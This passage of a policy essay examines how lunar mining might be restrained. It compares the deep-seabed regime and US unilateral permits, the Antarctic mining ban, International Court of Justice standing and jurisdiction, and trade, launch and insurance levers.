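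Published logs would show whether the operator had kept to its terms. Under Article XI, states already agree to report the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". IISL (2026) suggested to the Legal Subcommittee that these reports could include timelines, technical methods and, for complex work on a celestial body, details of the payloads. In the United Nations' *Outer Space*, a transcript of the subcommittee's 2026 session, the American delegate cites several such submissions since 2024. A mining log could add tonnes removed, positions, software versions and every time a person overrode the system. The log would also give a country whose seismometer was crushed some of the evidence it needs to prove fault. Satellite pictures of the pit would provide a check on the figures.

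Irreversible steps should wait for a human decision. These might include entering a crater that scientists have not sampled or taking more than a set share of its ice. The requests must be rare enough for someone to think about each one, because a person who approves 300 a day will soon approve them all. Chatzipanagiotis cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight-control software left pilots too little time to react. Government officials should make the largest of these decisions, because a company employee can halt a robot to protect the company's interests but has no authority to agree for the state.

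These terms cost money, mostly through delay. Investors may refuse to pay for a plant that a ministry could stop at the next threshold. Governments can reduce this risk by publishing the grounds for refusal in advance and letting companies apply early. If a review took 120 days, as under the American proposal, and the total mined doubled every year, a company that applied at 75 per cent of its cap would have an answer before its machines had to stop. If the total doubled every month, the company would have to apply at about 6 per cent, before it had reached the previous threshold. The rule would then slow the mine, which is part of its purpose. Keeping logs should cost little, since autonomous machines already record most of the information, and a government could delay publication to protect trade secrets.

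The more serious objection is that operators would move to states that require less. Shipowners have done this for decades, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping by tonnage. Countries inspect the ships that visit their ports and can detain unsafe ones. The Moon has no ports, but every mine needs a rocket and most will need customers. A launching state could refuse to carry mining equipment whose licence lacked a cap and a log. It has some reason to do so, because it stays liable for the equipment even if the owner sells it. NASA could also buy lunar water only from mines that met these terms. Since American companies launch most of the mass that reaches orbit, the United States could impose such conditions on much of the industry by itself. It could not impose them on China, which has its own rockets and could buy lunar ice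 itself.

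## Can states that refuse a rule be bound by it?

China could ignore American conditions on lunar mining, and the United States could ignore any conditions that China and others agreed at the UN. A treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it. The states most likely to mine are also the most able to proceed without the others' agreement. Governments have faced this problem on the deep seabed and in Antarctica, with opposite results so far.

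### How the seabed regime grants permission

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals of the seabed beyond national waters are the common heritage of mankind, and nobody can own them except through an international regime. The International Seabed Authority runs that regime for about 170 states. Companies are mainly interested in the Pacific's Clarion-Clipperton Zone, where nodules on the seabed contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

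To mine the nodules, which belong to everyone, a company needs a member state to sponsor it. An applicant sponsored by an industrial country also has to offer the Authority a second site, which goes to developing countries or to the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm. A commission of experts reviews the application, and a Council of 36 members decides. The procedure favours the applicant, because if the commission recommends approval, the Council can refuse only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. Three of these groups have four members, so two members of any one of them can block a refusal.

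The Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts by January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026), but none for commercial mining, because its members have not agreed on the rules. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, invoked a clause that gave the members two years to finish the rules. They missed that deadline and a later one in 2025, and the Council again failed to finish the rules in July 2026.

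Members have not agreed on how to share the money either. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes two options, direct payments to states and a common heritage fund to which states would apply. The Convention also provides for help to countries whose land-based mines would lose business. An environmental group told delegates that, by independent consultants' estimates, South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining taxes. The Authority could not compensate them and still have a surplus to share. So far, developing countries have received training places and scientific cooperation, but no mining revenue.

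### The concessions of 1994

The United States and several other industrial countries rejected the original 1982 terms, which would have made companies transfer technology, limited production, and required states to finance the Enterprise. In 1994 negotiators dropped or softened these terms. They also reserved a Council seat for the country with the largest economy when the Convention entered into force, which was the United States. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *Between Rocks and a Hard Place* describes the deal as all but guaranteeing the United States a permanent veto.

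Germany, Japan, France and the United Kingdom then joined. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate with the Convention, but the Senate has never approved either. Other members still keep a place open for the United States. When they elected part of the Council in July 2026, Italy took its seat on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined.

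### The American applications

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under the 1980 act. Five days later, The Metals Company's American subsidiary announced that it had applied. Its application overlapped with areas that the Authority had reserved for developing countries and already contracted to the company's other subsidiaries, which Nauru and Tonga sponsor. Nauru had revised its sponsorship agreement and promised not to oppose the American application, except to defend its own rights or reputation.

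In January 2026 NOAA allowed companies to apply for an exploration licence and a commercial permit together, and The Metals Company did so the next day. On 30 September, conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification of one of the company's exploration applications, an intermediate step before a licence. The plaintiffs say that NOAA withheld documents the public should have seen, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, which is one of the plaintiffs. In November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, Marine Technology News reported in *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

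Other governments objected strongly. China accused Washington of disregarding international law, and Russia urged the United States to join the Convention. African states complained that applications outside the regime covered about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause on seabed mining.

The Authority's members have done much less than they have said. Article 137 of the Convention forbids them to recognise rights to minerals taken outside the regime, and the Authority says they should also stop their nationals from taking part in such mining. Yet Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Council renewed the Nauru subsidiary's contract in July. Several governments said the renewal would not affect the outcome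 of an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations. The two subsidiaries had already taken the Authority to an international tribunal over that inquiry, and on 18 July the tribunal told the Authority to give them more information about it.

Investors have taken the lack of recognition more seriously. Lockheed Martin has two American exploration licences from 1984, but it put off work at sea because it wanted the Authority to recognise its title first. Low metal prices may explain some of the delay. The lack of recognition now seems to deter investors less. In 2025 Lockheed was reportedly considering letting other companies mine its sites, and The Metals Company announced an investment by Korea Zinc, even though South Korea is a party to the Convention.

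The regime's slowness has hurt companies that stayed within it. The Norwegian firm Loke, which held two of the Authority's contracts, went bankrupt in April 2025 and said that uncertainty over the rules had made it hard to raise money. The Metals Company gave the same uncertainty as a reason for turning to the US government. Companies have a reason to seek approval from individual governments when a common regime never reaches a decision.

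### What may bind the United States anyway

The United States holds that the seabed regime is a contract that binds only the states that signed it, while the older freedom of the high seas binds everyone. The legal scholar James Kraska also argues that the United States has objected persistently enough to be exempt from any customary rule that might have grown out of the regime.

The United States has not objected consistently. In 1970 it voted for a General Assembly declaration that the seabed was the common heritage of mankind and that an international regime should govern its resources. Congress's 1980 seabed mining act also anticipated that a treaty would define the principle. The United States can answer that it accepted the principle before states had negotiated its content, and then rejected the content. This is a good argument against being bound by the International Seabed Authority's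 licensing powers, but a poor one against the rule that no state may claim sovereignty over the seabed, because the United States itself disclaims such sovereignty.

On the Moon, Article II of the Outer Space Treaty binds the United States, China and Russia because they joined the treaty, but a new licensing body would bind only the states that accepted it.

In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) separates ownership of seabed nodules from the duty to prevent pollution. He argues that the duties to prevent harm, take due care and assess environmental effects in advance bind the United States as customary law, even though the International Seabed Authority's licensing rules do not. Mining stirs up sediment that drifts beyond the licensed area, and lander exhaust spreads in a similar way on the Moon. Other states could therefore object to contamination without first settling who may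 own the ice, although this would not help them against a miner that removed the ice cleanly.

### How Antarctica came to be closed

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty froze the territorial claims of seven states but did not mention minerals. After the oil crisis of 1973, the governments with a vote under the treaty feared a rush to extract them, and in 1977 they agreed to hold off while they negotiated rules. In June 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining if a commission agreed by consensus to open an area and a smaller committee approved the operator's plan.

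The convention needed ratification by 16 of the 20 voting states, including every state with a territorial claim. In May 1989, two months after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska, Australia announced that it would not sign, and France also turned against the convention. Australia claims about 42 per cent of the continent, so its refusal alone could stop the convention from taking effect. No state ever ratified it.

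One state's refusal made it possible to mine the seabed outside the regime, whereas two refusals kept mining out of Antarctica. The outcomes differed partly because states in Antarctica had already promised to show restraint while they disagreed. A company that mined there without general agreement would also have provoked the state that claimed the ground, and a claimant that licensed a mine alone would have provoked every state that rejected its claim.

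In 1991 the 26 states that then had a vote under the Antarctic Treaty adopted the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. All 26 ratified it, and it took effect in 1998. The states with a vote can lift the ban at any time if they all agree. From 2048, a review could also lead to a change if a majority of the parties supported it, including at least 20 of the original 26. The change would take effect only if three-quarters of the states with a vote at the time ratified it, including all of the original 26, so each of those 26 keeps a veto.

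The United States insisted on a right to withdraw. If a change adopted after the review has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and withdraw two years later. Even if a conference adopted a change in 2048, no state could withdraw this way before 2053.

The Antarctic mining ban has held partly because states have given up little by accepting it. Ice about two kilometres thick on average covers nearly all the land, and nobody has found a deposit that would be profitable to mine. Russia has surveyed offshore basins that may hold oil, but describes the work as scientific. The ban also covers the states best able to break it, the United States, Russia and China, which all have votes and may inspect one another's bases. *From the Romans to the Stars* (Vitoloni, 2024) treats the moratorium as one solution to the overuse of shared resources. It suggests that states can agree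 on a ban before an industry exists, but is weak evidence that they would keep one after somebody found a rich deposit.

From 1983 Malaysia, then outside the Antarctic Treaty, campaigned at the UN against what it saw as a club of rich countries running the continent. It wanted Antarctica to be managed for all mankind. The treaty's members kept control, and Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011.

### Complaining on everyone's behalf

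A country with no lander and no money at stake might want to take the ice company's government to court. The International Court of Justice once made such cases very difficult. In 1966 it dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought against South Africa over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, because neither country had a legal right of its own at stake. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case.

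The court has since become more open to claims by states that were not specially injured. In 2012 it heard Belgium's complaint that Senegal had neither prosecuted nor extradited Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture. It held that any party to the Convention against Torture may bring such a complaint, because every party has an interest in the others' compliance. In 2022 it applied the same reasoning when The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, ruling by 15 votes to 1 that The Gambia could sue even though most of the refugees had fled to Bangladesh.

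Under Töpfer's parallel with genocide law, the parties to the Outer Space Treaty would have a similar common interest. Judges might hesitate to accept this, because the other two treaties protect people from atrocities, while the Outer Space Treaty also protects each state's freedom to act. Australia's whaling case against Japan is a closer parallel, because the court ruled for Australia without requiring it to show any particular loss.

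The greater obstacle is jurisdiction. The Outer Space Treaty has no clause that lets parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice, as the torture and genocide conventions do. A state could sue only if the other side agreed, or if both had made general declarations accepting the court's authority. About two-fifths of the UN's members have made one. The United States withdrew its declaration after Nicaragua sued it in the 1980s, and China and Russia have none.

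Japan, Luxembourg and Mexico have all made declarations accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Mexico could therefore probably sue Japan or Luxembourg over a mining licence, subject to the exceptions in their declarations, but it could not sue over an identical licence from the United States, which has no declaration. Litigation would put most pressure on governments that already accept the court's jurisdiction. Governments can also withdraw their consent. In 2015, a year after losing the whaling case, Japan excluded disputes about living marine resources from its declaration. It left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, though it also stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

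Mexico also could not easily challenge an American mine by suing a country that buys from it. In 1995 the International Court of Justice declined to rule on Portugal's case against Australia over a treaty with Indonesia on oil and gas off East Timor. The court would first have had to judge whether Indonesia had acted lawfully, and Indonesia had not accepted its jurisdiction. It declined even though it agreed that the duty to respect self-determination, the right at issue, is owed to all states.

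No court has ruled on what Article II of the Outer Space Treaty lets a government license, so judges would have little precedent to work from. In 2004 an American court dismissed a claim by Gregory Nemitz, who said he owned the asteroid Eros and had billed NASA for parking a spacecraft there. The court found that the treaty had given him no property rights, but left open whether a government could grant them.

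### An opinion instead of a judgment

The advisory opinion that Schrogl proposes would avoid the problem of jurisdiction, because the UN General Assembly can request one by a vote and no state can veto the request. The opinion could matter even though it would not be binding. In 2019 the court advised that the United Kingdom should end its administration of the Chagos Islands, a British territory in the Indian Ocean that Mauritius claims. The British government rejected the opinion, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty to hand the islands over to Mauritius.

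States can find it hard to agree on what to ask a tribunal. In July 2026, members of the International Seabed Authority considered asking its tribunal whether the ban on appropriating the seabed had become customary law, which would bind the United States. Many supported the idea in principle, but others objected to the wording or timing, and the members postponed the matter until 2027.

Opponents of national mining laws would also have to choose their question carefully. If the General Assembly asked whether all extraction is appropriation, the court might well say no, which would give the licensing states the authority they now lack. A narrower question would be safer, such as whether a state appropriates a deposit when its company holds the only accessible site until the deposit runs out.

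### Buyers, rockets, insurers and title

States that cannot sue a miner can still make mining less profitable. In *Combating unregulated mining*, Wang (2026) proposes that governments treat seabed mining outside the regime as they treat illegal fishing, with port controls, sales restrictions and limits on subsidies. These measures can constrain countries that never joined the relevant treaty. In 2015 the European Union warned Thailand that it might ban Thai seafood because of poor controls on fishing. Thailand rewrote its fisheries law, and the EU withdrew the warning in 2019.

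The pressure on Thailand worked because it wanted to sell in Europe. Suppose a limit on extraction would cost a lunar miner 10 per cent of its revenue, and the buyers who insist on the limit account for 30 per cent of demand. The miner would earn more by accepting the limit, unless it could sell the rejected output to someone else at nearly the same price. Helium-3 for use on Earth would have to cross a border, and Interlune's customer Bluefors is Finnish, so the EU could set conditions on the import. Lunar water sold to refuel a spacecraft would not cross a border. Its first buyers would probably be space agencies and their contractors, so the governments that want the mine would decide whether to insist on a limit.

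The United States already reviews payloads before launch, including those of foreign companies, and can refuse any that would breach its international obligations. Companies can sometimes launch elsewhere. In 2018 the American firm Swarm launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission, and the regulator later fined it $900,000. The regulator could fine Swarm because it was an American company. Nobody could fine a Chinese state company in this way. Factories that made most of their own parts on the Moon would also need few launches, so governments would have to attach their conditions to the first shipments.

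Insurers can refuse to cover a mine that breaks an agreed rule, but rich operators can do without them. When Western governments barred their insurers from covering Russian oil sold above a set price, Russia moved much of it on older tankers with other insurance. A government, or a company as large as SpaceX, could bear the risk of a lunar mine itself.

Buyers also need to know that they will own what they pay for. After Chile nationalised its copper mines, the American company Kennecott pursued claims to the copper abroad, and in 1972 a French court temporarily blocked payment for a cargo. Kennecott could bring the case because it claimed to have owned the mine. Nobody has an earlier title to lunar ice, so it is hard to see who would bring such a case. The Outer Space Treaty also has no counterpart to the Convention's Article 137, so a government would probably have to pass a law if it wanted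 its courts to reject a miner's title. Vitoloni counts Brazil as a fifth state whose law recognises ownership of extracted resources. An early miner may only need its title to be recognised in its buyers' countries.

### Which conditions hold on the Moon

| Condition that helped restraint | Antarctica | Deep seabed | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects a profit soon | Yes | Less so since 2025 | Yes for ice, but helium-3 already has buyers |
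| All the states able to mine have accepted the rule | Yes | No, the United States is outside | Yes for Article II, but no rule limits how much they take |
| Nobody mines while states disagree | Yes | Only the Convention's members are held back | No |
| A state that refuses needs something from the others | Yes, a vote and working relations on the continent | Yes, investors, processing plants and respect for its rights at sea | Yes for most states, much less for those with their own rockets |

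The third condition seems to matter most, since the 1988 minerals convention failed without opening Antarctica to mining. On the Moon, states would have to create that condition by promising to keep mining below a certain scale until they had agreed on rules. Only China, Russia, the United States and a few others could break such a promise, so it could work without every government signing it.

But the United States and China need each other's cooperation. In comments published by Duke Law (2026), the lawyer Coalter Lathrop warned that bypassing the Authority would undermine the regime the United States relies on for navigation, fisheries and submarine cables. CSIS's *The Risks of U.S. Deep-Sea Mining* adds that China and others could use the opening to rewrite the rules of the sea in their favour. On the Moon, each country wants the other to land at a safe distance and keep dust off its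 equipment. If the United States dismissed China's objections to an American mine, it could hardly expect China to respect a safety zone around that mine.

Smaller states cannot make that threat. They could refuse to host ground stations, buy the products or join the missions, but many of them want to take part. A limit the major space powers negotiated among themselves might restrain mining better than a treaty with a hundred members and no American, Chinese or Russian signature. But it would invite the same complaint that Malaysia made about Antarctica, and those powers would have less reason to let others into the negotiations once their own machines were mining.
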